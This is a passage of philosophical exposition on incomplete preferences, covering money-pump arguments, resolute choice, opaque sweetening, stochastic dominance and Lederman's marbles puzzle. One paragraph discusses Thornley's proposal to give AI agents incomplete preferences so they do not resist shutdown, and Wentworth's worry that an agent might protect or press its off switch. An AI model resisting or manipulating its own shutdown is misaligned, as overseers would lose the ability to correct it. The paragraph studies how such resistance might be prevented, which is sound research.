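This loss could not happen if A and B were equally good, because the person would then strictly prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap. It is possible because some incomparable options remain incomparable when one of them gets slightly worse. Philosophers call a slightly worse version of an option a souring and a slightly better one a sweetening. Under the Pareto order with finitely many payoffs, any two incomparable options remain incomparable after a small enough souring of either, because each is better than the other by some margin on at least one payoff.

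But the person does not have to make either swap, and may stop at B. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a swindler who tried this might only have exchanged B for A. Gustafsson therefore looks for a series of offers that a rational person with a gap would have to accept.

### The money-pump argument for completeness

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson assumes that the person knows every offer in advance, because losing to someone who knows more doesn't show that they are irrational.

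The argument begins with a two-step problem in which a person can keep A or give it up for a later choice between A⁻ and B. Four premises lead to a rule of precaution.

1. **Unexploitability.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Giving up A and then taking A⁻ is therefore an irrational series of choices.
2. **Decomposition.** If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
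3. **Separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach. By the time they choose between A⁻ and B, A has gone, so taking A⁻ is not irrational. The mistake must have been to give up A.
4. **Independence of future choices.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact do later. Giving up A is therefore irrational even if they go on to take B.

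The resulting rule is never to give up an option for a later choice between a souring of it and something not better than it. Anyone who follows this rule keeps A in the two-step problem. Gustafsson then uses the same rule to construct a pump that works. Let A⁻⁻ be (4, 1), a souring of A⁻, and B⁻ be (3, 2), a souring of B. The person holds A and receives up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series.

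| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | offer 2 | accept |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | offer 3 | either |
| 3 | B | offer 4 | accept |
| 4 | B⁻ | keep A | either |

The last column comes from working backwards. At offer 4, A and B⁻ are incomparable, so the person may take either. At offer 3, refusing B could leave them with B⁻, which is worse than B, or A, which is not better, so the rule requires them to take B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, which are incomparable. At offer 1, refusing A⁻ could leave them with A⁻⁻, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything better, so they must accept. They end up with A⁻, although they could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

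The full argument needs four more premises.

5. **Backward induction.** The person predicts their own later choices and takes them into account. Gustafsson needs this only at points that they can reach without an irrational choice.
6. **Symmetrical gaps.** A gap survives some souring of one option, and if so, it also survives some souring of the other.
7. **Possibility.** Someone could face these four offers.
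8. **Invulnerability.** If a set of preferences forces a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The sixth premise is safe to assume for Pareto orders whose payoffs can vary continuously. The eighth premise makes the frequency of such offers irrelevant. That is fine for an argument about rationality, but the frequency matters to anyone who wants to know how much people lose in practice because of gaps.

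The rule of precaution seems too strict for a person who always settles gaps in the same way and is certain that they would take B over A⁻. Gustafsson replies that none of the premises behind the rule refers to what the person expects to do. The objection succeeds only if abandoning the habit when the time came would be irrational, which would violate separability. The two main replies to the argument also reject separability.

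### Choosing a plan or remembering refusals

A person who compares whole plans at the start sees that the four offers can lead to A, A⁻, A⁻⁻, B or B⁻. Only A and B are undominated, so the person chooses a plan that leads to one of them and carries it out. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

Someone with incomplete preferences never has to act against a preference to keep to the plan. A person who plans to keep A must turn down B at offer 3 and B⁻ at offer 4, but prefers neither to A. If someone instead has cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a plan to keep A may require them to refuse C even though they prefer it.

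The drawback is that a past decision now limits what the person may do, and Gustafsson asks why it should. A plan that ended with B⁻ looked bad at the start only because a plan that ended with B was available. By offer 4, B is no longer available, and the person has no preference between B⁻ and A. If taking B⁻ would not be irrational at that point, then B⁻ counts as a possible result of refusing offer 3, and the money pump works again. Defenders of planning must therefore hold that the plan itself makes taking B⁻ irrational, even though it would not be irrational for someone with the same preferences who reached offer 4 without a plan.

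Other ways of keeping to a plan give up more. The person could decide, when adopting the plan, that A is better than B⁻, but this closes the gap in their preferences, as Gustafsson says a rational person must. They could bind themselves to refuse later offers, but the original problem did not include that option, and it might carry a charge. They could also care about not being exploited for its own sake. Gustafsson regards this as a concern with sunk costs, because the better option is no longer available by the time the concern affects a choice.

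Even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, a person who keeps to such plans avoids the loss. The dispute is about whether their preferences are rational.

Another reply is that, instead of following a plan, the person can remember their past options and never take anything worse than one they could have had earlier. After swapping A for B, they refuse A⁻. In the four-offer problem, they would refuse A⁻⁻ because they have already turned down A⁻, and B⁻ because they have already turned down B. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B, so caution is no longer a reason to take A⁻.

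Two people who hold B and have the same preferences may have to respond differently to an offer of A⁻ because one of them used to hold A. Anyone following the rule also needs a record of everything they have passed over. If they once turned down both A and B for something they have since lost, and only A⁻ and B⁻ are left, a strict version of the rule forbids both. A workable version has to act as a tie-breaker among the options that remain. As refusals accumulate, the person's choices may look more and more like those of someone with complete preferences.

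In 2023 Sami Petersen proved that a rule combining planning with memory prevents these losses, even when chance affects what happens. An agent following it picks among the plans that are undominated from where it stands, and drops any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. The result supports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give artificial agents incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down and use no resources to influence it. John Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that agents with incomplete preferences would follow dominated strategies, which Petersen's theorem disproves for agents that use this rule. Wentworth then raised a different worry, that an agent which has settled on a plan will act as if its preferences were complete, and that the plan might include protecting or pressing its own off switch.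 The theorem does not settle how the agent will treat the switch, but Petersen answered that the agent may still choose any of several plans at the outset, that unforeseen options can close only a limited number of the gaps in its preferences, and that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to prevent interference with the switch.

### Opaque sweetening

A gamble can be a poor choice even if its result is never worse than the alternative's. Let A⁺ be (7, 1) and B⁺ be (4, 3), which are A and B with one more unit of the first payoff. A and B⁺ are still incomparable, as are B and A⁺. The toss of a fair coin determines what each of two gambles pays.

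| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | A (6, 1) | B (3, 3) |
| **Sweetened** | B⁺ (4, 3) | A⁺ (7, 1) |

The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced this puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, in 2010. Two attractive principles disagree about it.

Statewise maximality compares the results of gambles in each state. If one gamble's result is not preferred to the other's in any state, a person need not prefer the first gamble. On heads, B⁺ is not preferred to Plain's A, and on tails, A⁺ is not preferred to Plain's B, so a person may choose Plain.

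Stochastic dominance compares the chances of each result, regardless of which state produces it. One gamble must be preferred to another if, for every possible result, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and a higher chance for some result.

| Chance of a result at least as good as | Plain | Sweetened |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| A⁺ | 0 | ½ |
| B⁺ | 0 | ½ |

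Sweetened does at least as well in every row and better in two, so a rational person must prefer it. Lederman (2023) warns in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that this standard definition can go wrong when preferences are incomplete. A safer test is to pair up equal portions of probability and check that one gamble is at least as good in every pair. Sweetened also passes this test if we pair A⁺ with A and B⁺ with B.

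Hare's argument for Sweetened uses a third gamble, which gives A⁺ on heads and B⁺ on tails. It beats Plain whichever way the coin lands. It also has the same chances of the same results as Sweetened, so a person who does not care which side of the coin gives which result should regard the two as equally good. By transitivity, Sweetened is then better than Plain.

Ryan Doody argued in 2019 that judging gambles state by state conflicts with transitivity, and Hare's third gamble shows how the conflict can arise. Someone who may decline to prefer Sweetened to Plain must either give up transitivity or deny that Sweetened and the third gamble are equally good. They can consistently deny this, since in each state one of those two gambles yields A⁺ and the other yields B⁺, which are incomparable. But then it matters to them which side of a fair coin yields which prize.

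Whether Plain is undominated therefore depends on how the chooser extends their preorder from results to gambles. If the extended preorder respects stochastic dominance, Plain is not on the boundary, and a chooser who follows Sen's rule would not pick it.

### Should the states matter?

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend stochastic dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, but begin with what they consider the best argument against it. Before the coin lands, a person can be certain that once they know the result, they will not prefer Sweetened's outcome to Plain's. If they would have no such preference when fully informed, it is hard to see why they must have one now.

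One argument for this is that people may always defer to their better-informed selves. Francis and Gustafsson reply with two bets on a coin toss. One pays A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and the other pays A on heads and A⁺ on tails. The person knows that they will prefer one bet's result to the other's after the toss, but they should be indifferent beforehand. Deference fails here, so its defenders need to explain why it should hold specifically when the better-informed self has no preference.

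Miriam Schoenfield's deeper reason is that rules for uncertain choices are meant to help us get results we prefer. A person who takes Sweetened knows it will not get them a result they prefer to Plain's, so a rule requiring Sweetened makes them pursue something they do not care about, which Schoenfield calls an "expected-value fetish".

Francis and Gustafsson accept that rules for gambles should serve our preferences about results, but look at the considerations behind those preferences. In our example, Plain is two units ahead on the first payoff if the coin lands heads, and Sweetened is four ahead if it lands tails. On the second payoff, each is two units ahead in one state, so the differences balance. The first consideration therefore favours Sweetened and the second favours neither, even though we don't prefer Sweetened's result to Plain's in either state.

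They also show what happens if states with incomparable results count as neutral. Three gambles depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G₁** | A⁺ | B | A |
| **G₂** | A | A⁺ | B |
| **G₃** | B | A | A⁺ |

G₁ beats G₂ in state 1 and is incomparable with it in the others. G₂ beats G₃ and G₃ beats G₁ in the same way, so the preferences form a cycle. Statewise maximality does not itself produce this cycle, because it only permits a lack of preference. Doody accepts that one may choose the gamble that is ahead in one state and behind in none, but not that one must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting the choice are equally reasons for the preference.

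The positive argument starts with an easier case. Let C be strategy e (1, 1), which is no better than A or B on either payoff. Suppose a person does not care whether a fair coin gives A on heads and C on tails or the reverse, and likewise for B and C. These flips involve no gaps. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
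| **H₁** | A | B | C |
| **H₂** | C | B | A |
| **H₃** | B | C | A |
| **H₄** | B | A | C |

1. Each gamble differs from the next only by exchanging C with A or B between two states. The sure-thing principle tells the person to ignore the state in which nothing changes, so they are indifferent between H₁ and H₂, between H₂ and H₃, and between H₃ and H₄.
2. By transitivity, they are indifferent between H₁ and H₄. These differ only in that A and B have changed places in states 1 and 2. Using the sure-thing principle again, the person does not care which side of a coin pays A and which pays B.
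3. Plain is therefore as good as a gamble that pays B on heads and A on tails. Sweetened beats that gamble in both states, so it is better than Plain.

A defender of statewise maximality has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the assumption about C. Some philosophers do reject the sure-thing principle, because it rules out a common pattern of cautious choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. Rejecting the assumption about C looks harder. The defender would have to care which side of a coin gives a good prize and which gives a plainly worse one, and by the same reasoning would have to care about this for other pairs of prizes.

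### Lederman's puzzle

Accepting stochastic dominance leaves some cases unsettled. Lederman imagines Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and wants more of both. She cannot rank what she has against gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, or against gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. Lederman offers her a coin flip between these two trades. The flip gains her one marble and one matchstick on average, but she does not prefer either result to what she has.

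Strategy b raises the same question, because a coin flip between a and c beats it on average, though neither a nor c is preferred to b. Swapping the prizes between heads and tails makes no difference here, so Hare's argument does not apply.

Lederman shows that three plausible principles conflict.

- **Unidimensional expectations:** If only one good is at stake, and a person values each extra unit equally and is neutral about risk, a gamble is worth its average.
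- **Independence:** One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when it remains so after we mix both, in the same proportions, with any third gamble.
- **Negative dominance:** To prefer one gamble to another, a person must prefer at least one prize of the first to at least one prize of the second.

Mira values each marble and each matchstick equally and is neutral about risk. The first two principles then require her to prefer the coin flip.

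1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to her, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles. The roll of a four-sided die that gives each of these four results is therefore also worth nothing.
2. Improve two of the results. When she loses four matchsticks, she now also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks. The improved roll is better than keeping what she has.
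3. Two of the four results now gain her four marbles, with a change in matchsticks of −4 or 0. On average she loses two matchsticks, so this half of the roll is worth four marbles minus two matchsticks. The other half is worth four matchsticks minus two marbles for the same reason.
4. The improved roll is therefore as good as the coin flip, so she must prefer the coin flip to what she has.

Mira prefers a coin flip between the two trades to keeping what she has, even though she prefers neither prize to what she has. This violates negative dominance. Lederman finds such a preference strange. If Mira could choose freely among the two trades and keeping what she has, she could take any of the three, yet she must accept the coin flip when she can't choose a trade directly.

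Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance and offer an example in which violating it seems sensible. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. A second job offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The second job averages $150,000 and 30 days, so on average it is worse in both pay and holiday. Someone might well prefer the first job to the second without preferring it to either of the second job's possible packages.

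Another approach keeps negative dominance and gives up independence. Lederman proves that negative dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever its prizes are all comparable. On this theory, Mira must choose Sweetened over Plain but need not prefer the coin flip between the two trades. Lederman has no explanation for why independence should fail for someone who is neutral about risk, and does not choose between the two approaches.

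Statewise maximality fares worse, because it conflicts with unidimensional expectations even without independence. Suppose Mira can take one of two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. Under unidimensional expectations, the first gamble is worth nothing and the second is worth one marble. But she cannot rank their results in either state, so statewise maximality allows her to take the first.

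Hare developed and then rejected a theory that supports the state-by-state verdict by letting a person weigh the goods differently in each state. Under this theory, Mira could turn down a coin flip that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. If she values a matchstick at 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails, the possible gain is worth 0.1 and the possible loss 0.999.

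If Mira's preferences were complete, she could satisfy all three of Lederman's principles, so the puzzle is some evidence that rational preferences are complete, though Lederman does not think it is strong evidence. If neither trade is better than, worse than, or just as good as what Mira has, and she knows this, nobody could give her a reason to form a preference between them.
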